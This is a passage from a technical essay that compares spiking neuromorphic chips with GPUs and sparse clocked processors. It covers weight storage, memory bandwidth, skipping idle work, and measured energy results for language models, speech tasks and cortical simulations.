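The largest of these needs two racks. The 8-billion-parameter model has about 4 GB of weights at 4 bits each, which take up a quarter of the memory on its 84 chips. Much of the rest goes to the users' caches. The chips can serve 28 users at once with 2,048 tokens per conversation, or 14 with 4,096. Either way, they can hold about 57,000 tokens in total, less than half of one 128,000-token conversation.

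Those 28 users each get a token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 a second. An RTX 4090 could hold the same 4 GB of weights in a sixth of its memory and read them 250 times a second, giving a single user at most 250 tokens a second. For one user, then, one gaming card comes fairly close to the speed of IBM's 84 cards. IBM's cards perform much better when many users want that speed at the same time, which is what DeBole and colleagues designed the system for.

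### The price of keeping everything on the chip

A brain-sized network would be far larger than any of these models. Its 10¹⁴ weights would take up 50 TB at 4 bits each. The table shows how many chips it would take to hold them, and how many to hold the 100 GB in Byrnes's estimate. The 500 MB figure for Groq 3, a recent digital chip that also keeps its weights in SRAM, comes from Hashrate Index. The table counts each TrueNorth synapse as one weight, although these synapses are less precise.

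| Chip | Fast memory per chip | Chips for 50 TB | Chips for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (spiking) | 256 million synapses | 390,000 | 780 |
| NorthPole | 192 MB | 260,000 | 521 |
| Groq 3 | 500 MB | 100,000 | 200 |
| Rubin GPU with HBM | 288 GB | 174 | 1 |

The 174 GPUs would fill two and a half of NVIDIA's racks. The NorthPole chips would fill about 900 of IBM's and contain over 200 square metres of silicon. At 30 kW per rack, they would use 27 megawatts. NVIDIA expects a 100-megawatt site to run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kW for each one including its share of everything else, so 174 of them would use about 0.4 megawatts. (A mostly silent network might use much less on either machine.)

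The extra silicon would add speed that a network running at the brain's pace can't use. With 10¹⁴ events a second and 10¹⁴ synapses, each weight is needed about once a second. A Rubin GPU can read its entire memory 67 times a second, and a NorthPole chip can read its own about 68,000 times a second. So for a single brain-sized model, Cannell's bottleneck mostly goes away once there is enough HBM to hold the weights. Six Rubin GPUs would have enough bandwidth for his 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and the other 168 would be needed only for their memory capacity.

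By the rough figures above, 10¹⁴ reads a second would take about 30 watts from on-chip memory and 2,400 watts from off-chip memory. The saving is small compared with the cost of 260,000 chips. Saving energy matters more in a robot, but a robot has even less room for the chips. Even the 100 GB model would need 521 NorthPole chips, which would use about 26 kW at about 50 watts per card.

Spikes give a chip no advantage in storing weights or reading them. An event-driven chip can skip reading a silent neuron's weights, but it still has to store them. TrueNorth would need more chips than NorthPole for the same number of synapses. A spiking chip can keep its weights in separate DRAM, as SpiNNaker2 can, but then it has to read them from off the chip, as a GPU does. It may read fewer weights if few neurons fire, but a clocked chip that skips zeros can do the same.

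Analogue designs need less power and space than digital ones, because one small device can both store a weight and multiply by it. They might eventually make AI cheaper to run, but they often require new materials and manufacturing methods. Vwani Roychowdhury of the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in NorthPole, told IEEE Spectrum that analogue systems "are yet to reach technological maturity". They wouldn't require spikes, since the same devices can multiply ordinary numbers.

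### Bringing dense memory closer

Groq and Cerebras relied on SRAM long before IBM built its rack. Groq filled large chips with it, and Cerebras filled a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. Ma and Patterson write that this approach was plausible when the companies were founded a decade ago, but that language models soon outgrew the memory on the chips, and both companies later had to add external DRAM. NVIDIA now sells racks of Groq 3 chips to work alongside its Rubin GPUs, combining the speed of SRAM with the capacity of HBM. It projects that the combination will process up to 35 times as much per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters.

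Taalas, a Canadian start-up, goes further than either company and builds a model's weights into the chip's wiring. A weight that never changes doesn't need a rewritable memory cell, so it can take up less space, and the chip doesn't have to fetch it. But a new model needs a new chip, and an AI that keeps learning would have to store what it learned in another memory. The fixed weights make the chip very unlike a brain, though it puts memory and arithmetic closer together than TrueNorth did.

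Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by 46% from 2022 to 2025. Prices of all kinds of memory jumped in 2026. Ma and Patterson suggest supplementing HBM with high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory that phones use for storage. One stack would hold 512 GB, over ten times as much as a comparable stack of HBM, and supply as many bytes per second.

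Flash suits a brain-sized network surprisingly well. Ninety-eight stacks could hold 50 TB and read 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes a second. Flash responds in microseconds, which is fast enough because a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. The block size is a bigger problem, because flash delivers data in blocks of about 4,096 bytes. If a spike needs 1,000 weights of 4 bits each, it uses only 500 bytes of the block, and the 98 stacks could then serve about 4 × 10¹³ events a second, less than half of what the network needs. It would help if each block stored the weights of neurons that tend to fire together.

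Flash also wears out with repeated rewriting, which is a serious problem for an AI that learns all the time. Ma and Patterson would use it only for data that rarely changes, such as the weights of a finished model. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that use flash as a main memory for both reading and writing. It found that flash allows larger batches and reduces the minimum number of GPUs, but only if it can be read about as fast as HBM and survive far more writes than it does now.

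Another option is to leave the weights in DRAM and move the arithmetic to them. Ma and Patterson distinguish two ways to do this, both of which use ordinary clocked processors. Putting small processors on the memory chips themselves gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but software has to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. Placing a separate processor chip under or beside the memory gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt, and the pieces can be about 1,000 times larger. They prefer the second approach for data centres. They think the first might work for mobile devices, because a phone runs a smaller model for a single user and has more need to save energy. A robot is in much the same situation.

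## Skipping idle work with and without spikes

A brain-sized network uses each weight only about once a second. A chip that processes every weight at every time step would waste nearly all of its work, whereas an event-driven chip does nothing until a spike arrives. Avoiding that waste is the best hardware argument for spiking chips. Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at the University of Manchester, says in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that his group's systems put processors to sleep when no spikes arrive.

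### The penalty for dense arithmetic

GPUs are fastest at dense matrix arithmetic, in which the chip stores and multiplies every entry of a table, including the zeros. Jacob Cannell, who raised the problem of memory bandwidth, also estimated how much work it would take to run a brain this way. Starting from the same 10¹⁴ synapses and 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, he made the estimate in two steps:

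- In the cortex, at most about a tenth of the possible connections between nearby neurons exist. A dense table has an entry for every possible connection, so it needs at least 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero.
- The program updates every entry 100 times a second, which takes 10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Only one operation in 1,000 involves both a real synapse and a real spike. Missing connections account for a factor of ten, and silent neurons for a factor of 100.

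Both factors depend on how the programmer sets up the problem. The factor of ten assumes someone has already divided the brain into well-connected patches. A single table for all 100 billion neurons would have 10²² entries, or 100 million for every synapse. Cannell expects the cerebellum to need especially heavy computation because its connections are even sparser. The factor of 100 comes from using 10-millisecond time steps, and one-millisecond steps would raise it to 1,000.

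The arithmetic would take far fewer GPUs than the memory would. About a dozen Rubin GPUs could perform 10¹⁷ multiply-accumulates a second at their peak rate. Storing 10¹⁵ one-byte entries would take about 3,500 GPUs, and reading all the entries 100 times a second for a single brain would take about 5,200. The 10¹⁴ real synapses would fit on about 350.

A clocked chip can avoid using a dense table, though, if its program keeps a list of the neurons that have just spiked and processes only their synapses, as the 2009 brain simulator that Carlsmith cites did. But CPUs and GPUs are built to work through long runs of neighbouring data, and they lose time when they have to look up where each value is. According to Scheffler's 2026 ETH Zurich doctoral thesis, *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions*, such work typically keeps less than 10% of the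 chips' arithmetic circuits busy.

Even so, a chip that runs at 10% of its capacity but skips 99.9% of the operations finishes in a hundredth of the time it would take at full capacity without skipping. At 10% of capacity, skipping saves time whenever more than 90% of the operations are unnecessary. A chip that uses more of its capacity while skipping can save time even when far fewer operations are unnecessary.

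### What clocked chips can skip

The simplest method is to stop the clock signal to an idle circuit. A gate on the clock wire blocks the signal, so the circuit's flip-flops hold their values without switching. The circuit can start again almost at once. The gate and its control logic add little overhead if one gate serves dozens of flip-flops, so this method saves energy overall even in circuits that are idle only a modest part of the time.

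Stopping the clock saves energy but not time, and it doesn't stop transistors from leaking current. Suppose a circuit uses 100 milliwatts when it is working, 10 of which are leakage. If it is idle 99% of the time, stopping the clock reduces its average power to about 11 milliwatts, nearly all of it leakage. To stop the leakage too, the chip has to cut power to the circuit, which erases ordinary on-chip memory and takes longer to reverse than stopping the clock. Digital spiking chips have the same problem, because they keep their weights and voltages in the same kind of memory.

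SpiNNaker2 uses clocks but also lets idle circuits sleep. Silicon Saxony, an industry association, describes the chip's architecture as "globally asynchronous and locally synchronous", meaning each part has its own clock instead of sharing one across the chip. Incoming messages interrupt the processors and give them work, and each core can adjust its voltage and clock speed to the load.

A second method is to store only the non-zero weights, along with their positions. The chip can record positions in a bitmap, with one bit for every possible connection, or list them one by one. The table gives the average number of bits per possible connection, assuming 8-bit weights and 16 bits for each listed position.

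| Share of zeros | Store everything | Bitmap and non-zero weights | List of weights and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| 90% | 8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 8 | 1.08 | 0.24 |

The bitmap saves space when more than an eighth of the weights are zero, and the list saves space when more than two-thirds are. At 90% zeros, the share in Cannell's estimate, a bitmap reduces his 1,000 TB table to 225 TB.

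Spiking and ordinary networks benefit about equally from skipping zero weights. Yan and colleagues compared matched pairs of the two, with up to 90% of the weights at zero. Storing the weights in a bitmap changed the ratio of their energy use by at most 0.1%, and also skipping the arithmetic for the zero weights changed it by at most 2.8%. Neither change affected which network used less energy in any of the 12 image tests. So the missing connections in Cannell's estimate are a reason to avoid dense tables, but not a reason to use spikes.

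Finding the positions of the nonzero weights takes much less work when the zeros follow a fixed pattern. NVIDIA's A100 GPU, from 2020, can skip half of a network's weights if exactly two in every group of four are zero. Each remaining weight needs only two extra bits to record its place in the group, so a group of four 8-bit weights shrinks from 32 bits to 20, and the arithmetic can run up to twice as fast. The engineer has to remove the weights and retrain the network. NVIDIA's *How Sparsity Adds Umph to AI Inference* (2020) reports that this causes no noticeable loss of accuracy. But a network with 99% zeros runs no faster than one with 50%, and one with 40% zeros gets no speedup until someone removes more weights.

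Mixture-of-experts models skip much larger pieces. A small part of the network, the router, selects which experts process each token, and the chip skips the rest. Virtually every frontier model now works this way, according to NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. Mixtral's router picks two of eight experts in each layer. The router needs little computation because it has only about a million weights in total, while each expert has 5.6 billion. The larger overheads are storing all the experts, moving tokens between chips that hold different ones, and waiting for the experts that receive the most tokens.

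How much time a chip saves by skipping idle experts depends on the batch size. For a single user, a chip running Mixtral reads 3.6 times fewer weights per token than the model stores. If each token's experts were picked at random, a batch of 16 tokens would need 99% of the experts, so the chip would read almost the whole model and save hardly any time. Larger batches would save time only once arithmetic became the limit, because the chip would do 3.6 times less of it.

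None of these methods fully exploits silent neurons, which account for most of Cannell's penalty. Silent neurons output zeros in different places for every input, so the chip has to find them as it runs. Finding them doesn't require spikes either. BrainChip sells its Akida chip as neuromorphic, but its *Akida Exploits Sparsity For Low Power in Neural Networks* describes the chip as mainly an accelerator for convolutional networks, the ordinary kind that recognises images. Akida skips multiplications by zero, while most accelerators perform them because their multipliers work together in a rigid grid.

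### The overhead of events

Finding the active neurons as the chip runs adds overhead, including the address of each active neuron, whether or not the messages are spikes. Identifying one of 1,000 neurons takes 10 bits, while a bitmap of which neurons spiked takes 1,000 bits, so addresses take fewer bits only if less than 10% of the neurons spike.

A message also needs routing information, and it passes through buffers and circuits that set the order of messages. Including this overhead, Yan and colleagues calculate that a spiking chip should switch from messages to a full stream once its spike rate exceeds 12–17%, depending on the precision of the weights.

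The overhead also grows with distance. For a network with four time steps and a 10% spike rate, Yan and colleagues found that the spiking version could use about half as much energy as the ordinary one if most messages stayed within a core. It lost that advantage when the average message crossed 0.46 links between cores. Published layouts they cite average 0.64 and 1.5 links. If both networks reused each weight many times, the spiking version lost its advantage at only 0.05 links, because moving messages then used most of the energy.

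Memory access also adds to energy use, since nobody can predict which weights the next spike will require. On-chip SRAM handles scattered reads well, but DRAM delivers data in larger pieces. In Yan and colleagues' worst case, each one-bit spike triggers its own 64-bit DRAM read, so each useful bit takes 64 times as much energy as it would if the chip could use all 64 bits.

Uneven load is another problem. Suppose 100 cores each receive an average of 100 spikes per time step, at random. The busiest core will typically receive about 125, so if the others wait for it, the step takes 25% longer than it would with the work spread evenly. If the average is only one spike per core, the busiest will typically receive four, and the step takes four times as long. Sparser activity therefore reduces the total work but spreads it less evenly. Real neurons often spike in groups, which makes the imbalance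 worse.

Many spiking chips bring back a shared time step, so their cores have to wait for one another. On Intel's Loihi, each core signals when it has handled all its spikes for a step, and the next step begins only when every core has finished. This barrier synchronisation guarantees that no spike arrives in the wrong step, but a few busy cores can hold up the whole chip, and the cores have to exchange signals even when no neuron has spiked. Unlike TrueNorth's steps, Loihi's can be as short as the work allows.

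### A spiking network on general-purpose cores

Scheffler tested how well clocked cores can run a spiking network with hardware support for irregular reads. He gave each core in a cluster of eight small general-purpose cores circuits that fetch data from the positions in a list. In a spiking layer, the list contains the positions of the inputs that spiked. The circuits reduce each step of the loop that adds up weights from seven instructions to one, the addition itself.

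The test used a spiking version of VGG11, an image-recognition network, to classify the small CIFAR-10 photographs in a single time step. With 16-bit numbers, the new circuits raised the share of arithmetic capacity in use from 9.3% to 52%, made the network 5.5 times faster, and cut its energy use by a factor of 3.3. Switching to 8-bit numbers improved speed and energy use by another factor of 1.7 each. The gains were smaller in layers with few input channels or very few spikes, partly because setting up each list takes time even when it is short.

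Scheffler then compared the cluster with chips built for spikes, using one layer of the same network over 500 time steps. The fastest was LSMCore, an array of 1,024 integrate-and-fire units.

| | Cluster, 16-bit | Cluster, 8-bit | LSMCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 12 nm | 12 nm | 40 nm |
| Number format | Floating-point | Floating-point | 4-bit |
| Time for the layer | 391 ms | 217 ms | About 46 ms |
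| Energy (LSMCore = 1) | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1 |

The cluster was thus 2.4 to 4.4 times more energy-efficient, although Scheffler elsewhere gives 2.2 as the lower figure. LSMCore was still 4.7 times faster than the 8-bit cluster. Intel's first Loihi, made on a 14-nanometre process, was slower than both versions of the cluster.

The cluster's figures come from detailed simulations of the finished circuit layout. Scheffler also tested the same kind of stream circuits in a real 432-core chip, but did not run this spiking network on it.

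The difference in manufacturing matters more. The energy needed to switch a circuit rises with the square of its voltage, and 40-nanometre chips often run at about 1.1 volts, whereas the simulated cluster runs at 0.8. The lower voltage alone would cut the energy by almost half, and smaller circuits reduce it further. The newer process could therefore explain the whole advantage of the 16-bit version, and possibly that of the 8-bit one. Scheffler replies that his cluster uses more precise numbers, which does put it at a disadvantage, but he doesn't calculate how far the two effects cancel.

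LSMCore is also fairly easy to beat. It is itself a clocked chip, so the comparison is between general-purpose and specialised clocked hardware. Scheffler's figures for power and capacity imply that the cluster uses roughly 14 pJ per synaptic event with 16-bit numbers and 8 pJ with 8-bit ones. TrueNorth uses 2.5 pJ at its best, on an older 28-nanometre process, though with much less precise weights.

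A good spiking chip may therefore still be three to six times more energy-efficient than these general-purpose cores, and more than that if both were made on the same manufacturing process. That is still far less than Cannell's factor of 1,000. An ASIC could use the same kind of sparse-stream circuits without the energy that general-purpose cores use to handle instructions, so the chip Byrnes has in mind should be more efficient than the cluster.

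### From spiking chips to sparse chips

Companies that make spiking chips have also moved towards skipping idle work in general. Loihi 2's graded spikes can carry integers, so the chip can send only the non-zero values of an ordinary neural network.

Each SpiNNaker2 chip contains 152 Arm cores and several accelerators, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. A slide presentation by SpiNNcloud, the Dresden company that sells the system, lists multiply-accumulate units among the accelerators. One of the chip's designers told Arm that the team added numerical accelerators for the power efficiency AI requires. He said SpiNNaker2 does very well on sparse data, such as a camera stream from which it can drop the 90–95% where nothing is happening.

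In October 2026, SpiNNcloud renamed itself Sparxity, a name it said supports its vision to "only compute what matters" (Sparxity, 2026). It had already described its architecture to the European Innovation Council, one of its funders, as "designed to exploit sparsity at scale". Its next chip, SpiNNext, will have built-in support for dynamic sparsity, where the parts of a network it can skip change with each input. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists generative AI as the chip's purpose.

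Sparxity has customers for its current chip. The company says it has made more than 70,000 chips across three designs, installed 12 racks and signed up more than 30 customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*). Its new system at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre has 656,640 cores (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*), which works out at 4,320 SpiNNaker2 chips.

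Sparxity says its current systems run some calculations 10 times faster and use 18 times less energy for certain machine-learning work. It aims for its future chips to run very sparse AI models up to 44 times faster. These are the company's own figures for selected tasks.

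## What measurements on real chips show

Intel says its Loihi-based systems can run AI models with 100 times less energy than conventional CPUs and GPUs, and up to 50 times faster. Some published tests show advantages that large or larger, but in one the GPU is ahead by a factor of 32. The result depends heavily on the conventional chip's batch size (how many inputs it processes at once), numerical precision and software quality. It also depends on whether the researchers measured the energy or estimated it.

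### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's chip, choosing one that suits the hardware. Nearly all its weights are −1, 0 or 1 (times a shared scale), so the chip adds, subtracts or skips each input. The model keeps a running state of fixed size instead of using attention with a growing cache of earlier tokens, so a token takes the same energy however long the text is. Each of the model's 24 blocks occupies one Loihi 2 chip.

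The main comparison was with NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board that draws up to 15 watts. Abreu and colleagues also tested an H100, a data-centre GPU. Every chip served a single user, and the ranges in the table cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Model | Chip | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written (mJ) | Energy per prompt token read (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, 370 million parameters | Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 |
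| Llama-style model, 400 million | Jetson | 13–15 | 719–1,200 | 6.8–11.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million | Jetson | 13–15 | 785–1,200 | 4.4–17.9 |
| Unadapted version of the 370-million model | H100 | 13–14 | 9,800–10,100 | 0.9–6.1 |
| Ordinary transformer, 370 million | H100 | 21–23 | 5,500–8,200 | 3.8–11.3 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 is almost three times as fast as the Jetson and uses about half the energy per token. The H100 uses about 25 times as much energy as Loihi 2 to run essentially the same model. But a chip can process many of a prompt's tokens together, and the H100 uses less energy than Loihi 2 to process prompts of 4,000 tokens or more. At 16,000 tokens, it uses only a quarter as much.

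The paper describes its Loihi 2 figures in two ways. According to the main text, the team implemented one block on one chip and estimated the rest. According to the appendix, the team then ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips and measured the power directly, which gave 405 mJ per token. The estimate from one block was 59 mJ, but it assumed that only one chip works at a time while the other 23 draw idle power, and it ignored traffic between chips. The full system was 1.7 times slower than estimated and used nearly seven times as much energy per token. Even the 405 mJ leaves out the layers that turn words into numbers and back, which would bring the total to 31 chips. Abreu and colleagues expect further optimisation to bring the energy close to the 59 mJ estimate.

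A later version of *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives much better figures for the same model: 59.4 tokens a second and 70.8 mJ per token, at most a tenth of the energy the Jetson uses. But these figures are based on the one-chip results, with an allowance of about 20% for communication between chips. The 24-chip measurement supports an energy saving of about half.

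The competing systems could also have done better. They used 16-bit numbers, and 4-bit weights would have cut the data they read by a factor of four. Their software was slow. A 500-million-parameter model takes up 1 GB at 16 bits, and the Jetson's memory can deliver at least 68 GB a second, enough for 68 tokens a second, but it produced about 15. The H100 can read at least 2 TB a second, enough for some 2,700 tokens a second with a 370-million-parameter model, but it produced fewer than 25. Most of its 10 joules per token was therefore used to keep a large GPU switched on while it waited for instructions.

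The models differ in quality too. On six standard tests, the model for Loihi 2 averaged 39.6%, compared with 41.1% for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 51.1% for Qwen2.5. Abreu and colleagues left the Llama-style model out of the tests because it was trained on Italian. Matching Qwen2.5's accuracy with the Loihi 2 design would probably require a larger model and more energy per token.

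This is also weak evidence for spikes, because the model hardly uses them. Its units send each other 16-bit numbers. The savings come from storing the weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, restricting them to three values, and skipping the 35% that are zero, all of which a clocked chip can also do. NorthPole, which has no spikes, outperformed an H100 by a wider margin on a model eight times larger.

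### Spiking language models on other chips

A more recent test isolates the effect of skipping silent inputs. In *SymbolicLight V2*, Liu (2026) built a 194-million-parameter model whose units exchange a mixture of one-bit spikes and small integers, with about half the inputs at zero. The model ran on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a clocked chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Liu tested three versions of the circuits with the same weights and compared them with an RTX 5090, a gaming GPU. Each chip generated 128 tokens for one user after a 32-token prompt.

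| Hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token | GPU's energy divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA that reads every weight | 475 | 0.061 | 6.6 |
| FPGA that skips the weights of silent inputs | 544 | 0.049 | 8.2 |
| The same, loading only the filled part of the cache | 643 | 0.044 | 9.1 |
| RTX 5090 | 407 | 0.403 | 1 |

Even when it read every weight, the FPGA used 6.6 times less energy than the GPU, so most of its advantage did not come from skipping silent inputs. Skipping them cut the FPGA's energy by about a fifth, though the card's temperature varied between runs and may have affected the result.

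Part of the FPGA's energy advantage comes from the GPU setup it was compared with. The FPGA worked with integers, while the GPU worked with 32-bit numbers. The GPU also ran in the fastest setting Liu found, which was not the most energy-efficient. In a separate test, storing the weights as 8-bit integers cut the GPU's energy use by 12%. Including the energy for reading the prompt also lowers the ratio, to 7.4 for a 32-token prompt and 2.8 for a 256-token prompt. The FPGA reads a prompt one token at a time, while the GPU reads all the tokens together. All these figures come from sensors on the cards, which nobody calibrated against each other, and they exclude the host computer's energy use.

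Idle power accounts for about 83% of the FPGA's energy per token. The card draws 23.6 watts when idle with the model loaded and 28.5 watts when generating text. Faster circuits save energy here mainly because each token takes less time and so uses less idle energy.

Liu's spiking model has a perplexity of 14.75, against 12.50 for an ordinary model trained on the same data (lower is better), and it scored below chance on a set of arithmetic and programming questions. Liu also ran it on a small board with Arm processors and compared it with SmolLM2, an ordinary model with 135 million parameters. With a 32-token prompt, SmolLM2 used 0.112 joules per token and Liu's model used 0.151. With 256 tokens, they used 0.165 and 0.377. SmolLM2 is smaller, which explains some of the gap, but a buyer who wanted a small language model for that board would have little reason to choose the spiking one.

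Spikes are a disadvantage on GPUs. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports that Liu's earlier spiking model generated 22.8 tokens a second on an RTX 2080 Ti, while a GPT-2 of similar size generated 91.5 and used about a third of the energy. The energy ratio is rough because it rests on a single power reading after each run. The spiking model is slower because the GPU has to update its units' voltages one step after another.

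The largest saving for a spiking language model comes from a simulation. *SpikeMLLM* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator designed for a 7-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The researchers estimate that it would process 393.7 tokens a second at 7.13 watts. An NVIDIA A800 running the original 16-bit model for one user processed 43.5 tokens a second at 184 watts. Dividing power by speed gives 18 mJ per token for the design and 4,200 mJ for the GPU, a ratio of more than 200.

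The GPU's figures were measured, but the accelerator's come from design software for a 28-nanometre process, a simulator and a model of the memory. Its 7.13 watts is hard to reconcile with the power memory normally uses. Seven billion 4-bit weights take up 3.5 GB, so generating 393.7 tokens a second for one user means reading about 1.4 TB a second. At the 24 pJ per byte that Ma and Patterson's figures imply for high-bandwidth memory, the reads alone would take 33 watts. Either the 7.13 watts leaves out most of the memory's power, or the speed includes prompt tokens, which share each read of the weights. The design's spikes are the binary digits of 4-bit integers, which the circuit shifts and adds, much as a bit-serial chip does for an ordinary network.

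### Audio and speech

Spiking chips do better on small networks that process a live signal. Pierro, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*, tested a network that removes background noise from speech, receiving a new slice of sound every 8 milliseconds. The Loihi 2 version had 90% of its weights pruned and used 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The Jetson ran a smaller, unpruned network, which used 32-bit numbers because the integer version ran no faster there. The two networks removed noise about equally well before the larger one was converted for Loihi 2, which reduced its quality somewhat.

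| Test | Loihi 2 | Jetson | Jetson's energy divided by Loihi 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slice at a time, at full speed | 13 µJ | 15,724 µJ | 1,200 |
| The same, with the Jetson taking ten slices together | 13 µJ | 1,936 µJ | 149 |
| One slice every 8 ms (calculated) | 1,128 µJ | 36,528 µJ | 32 |
| The same, with the Jetson taking ten slices together (calculated) | 1,128 µJ | 3,720 µJ | 3.3 |
| Whole 30-second recordings, one at a time | 186 mJ | 1,513 mJ | 8.1 |
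| Whole recordings, with the Jetson taking 256 together | 186 mJ | 5.9 mJ | 0.03 |

The first four rows give energy per slice, and the last two give energy per recording. The results range from a 1,200-fold energy advantage for Loihi 2 to a 32-fold advantage for the Jetson.

The first two rows describe chips that never have to wait for sound, which is not how a headset works. Pierro and colleagues therefore rescaled their measurements to the speed of live audio:

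average power = idle power + (working time ÷ 8 ms) × extra power while working

Loihi 2 needs 0.076 ms for each slice, so it works for about 1% of the time. The published figures imply that it draws about 0.14 watts when idle, which accounts for almost all of its 1,128 µJ per slice. The Jetson draws about 3.9 watts when idle. In live use, then, the 32-fold advantage comes mainly from the Loihi 2 chip drawing less idle power than the Jetson board, and how efficiently either one processes a slice hardly matters.

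The threefold figure seems to understate Loihi 2's advantage over the Jetson. Ten slices take 80 ms to arrive, but the Jetson's 3,720 µJ per slice is consistent with a calculation that counts only 8 ms of idle power for each group of ten. If the Jetson had to stay on for the whole 80 ms, it would use about 32,000 µJ per slice, and Loihi 2 would keep a 28-fold advantage. Collecting ten slices would also delay the first by 72 ms, but the whole task allows only 40 ms. A threefold gap is more realistic for a Jetson that shares its idle power among about ten live streams.

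The denoising network, like the language model, sends multi-bit numbers. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications*, Shoesmith, Knight and colleagues (2025) tested networks that send one-bit spikes. They trained the networks on a GPU to recognise spoken digits, using Eventprop, which calculates exact gradients from spike times. A model of the inner ear had already converted the recordings into spikes. The trained networks lost almost no accuracy when moved to Loihi 2 with 8-bit weights. The Jetson ran the same networks with 32-bit numbers. The table gives the energy per recording in millijoules.

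| Units in the hidden layer | Loihi 2 | Jetson, one recording at a time | Jetson, 64 or 128 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.19 | 82.3 | 3.7 |
| 512 | 0.27 | 85.0 | 6.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 92.0 | 15.5 |

With one recording at a time, the Jetson uses 180 to 430 times as much energy as Loihi 2. The size of the network barely affects the Jetson's energy use, because the Jetson spends most of its time starting programs. It starts three for every millisecond of sound, and each start takes about 10 microseconds. Batching spreads those starts over many recordings and cuts energy use by a factor of up to about 20, but it increases the time to an answer from about 26 ms to between 100 and 160 ms. Even with batching, the Jetson uses 19 to 31 times as much energy as Loihi 2, which answers in less than 3 ms.

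This is the best result for one-bit spikes among these tests, because the advantage persists with batching. Two choices in the test may exaggerate it. Shoesmith and colleagues loaded one recording into Loihi 2's memory and processed it repeatedly, so the result excludes the energy needed to get sound into the chip. They also had the GPU simulate a spiking network one millisecond at a time. An engineer recognising spoken digits on a Jetson would use an ordinary network that processes longer stretches of sound at once, which the study did not include.

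### Simulating brain tissue

Simulating spiking neurons should favour spiking hardware more than any other job, because a digital accelerator can't run an ordinary neural network instead. The usual benchmark is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Simulators normally advance it in steps of 0.1 ms.

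| Year | Team | Hardware | Speed | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Sacha van Albada and colleagues | SpiNNaker | 20 times slower than real time | About 6 µJ |
| 2018 | Sacha van Albada and colleagues | Cluster of ordinary processors | 4.6 times slower | About 6 µJ |
| 2018 | James Knight and Thomas Nowotny | One V100 GPU | About half of real time | About 0.5 µJ |
| 2019 | Oliver Rhodes and colleagues | SpiNNaker | Real time | About 0.6 µJ |
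| 2022 | Anno Kurth and colleagues | One server with ordinary processors | 1.5 times faster than real time | About 0.3 µJ |
| 2022 | Arne Heittmann and colleagues | IBM cluster of FPGAs | 4 times faster | About 0.8 µJ |
| 2023 | Kevin Kauth and colleagues | Aachen cluster of FPGAs | 20 times faster | About 0.05 µJ |

In 2018, SpiNNaker had no energy advantage over ordinary processors, and a single GPU beat both. A year later, Rhodes and colleagues made SpiNNaker 20 times faster on the same chips by dividing the work differently among its processors. A comparison that uses the first working version of a program can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Software for the competing hardware improved as well. SpiNNaker's 2019 result is more impressive than it looks because SpiNNaker uses a much older manufacturing process than the V100 GPU.

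The task consists entirely of spikes, yet the fastest and most efficient machine in the table is a set of clocked digital chips that engineers configured for this one job. These chips are close to the kind of hardware Byrnes predicts. But the table doesn't include a recent spiking chip such as Loihi 2, which might do better.

All of these machines are far less efficient than the brain. At 0.05 µJ per event, a brain-scale system with 10¹⁴ events a second would need 5 megawatts. The short time steps account for part of this energy use. In each simulated second, the model's 300 million synapses carry roughly a billion events, but a simulator also has to update each of the 77,000 neurons 10,000 times, which adds 770 million updates.

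For larger networks, the published figures mostly describe capacity. Intel says that Hala Point, its machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, can run 1.15 billion neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. It can process 380 trillion synapses a second, nearly four times the low estimate of 10¹⁴ events a second for the brain. At its maximum power of 2,600 watts, that is about 7 pJ per synapse. But like NorthPole, Hala Point reaches its storage limit long before its speed limit. It can store only 128 billion synapses, so holding the brain's 10¹⁴ would take about 780 Hala Points, which could draw up to 2 megawatts.

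Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a system of similar size, in August 2025. It has 960 spiking chips with about 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and it draws about 2,000 watts.

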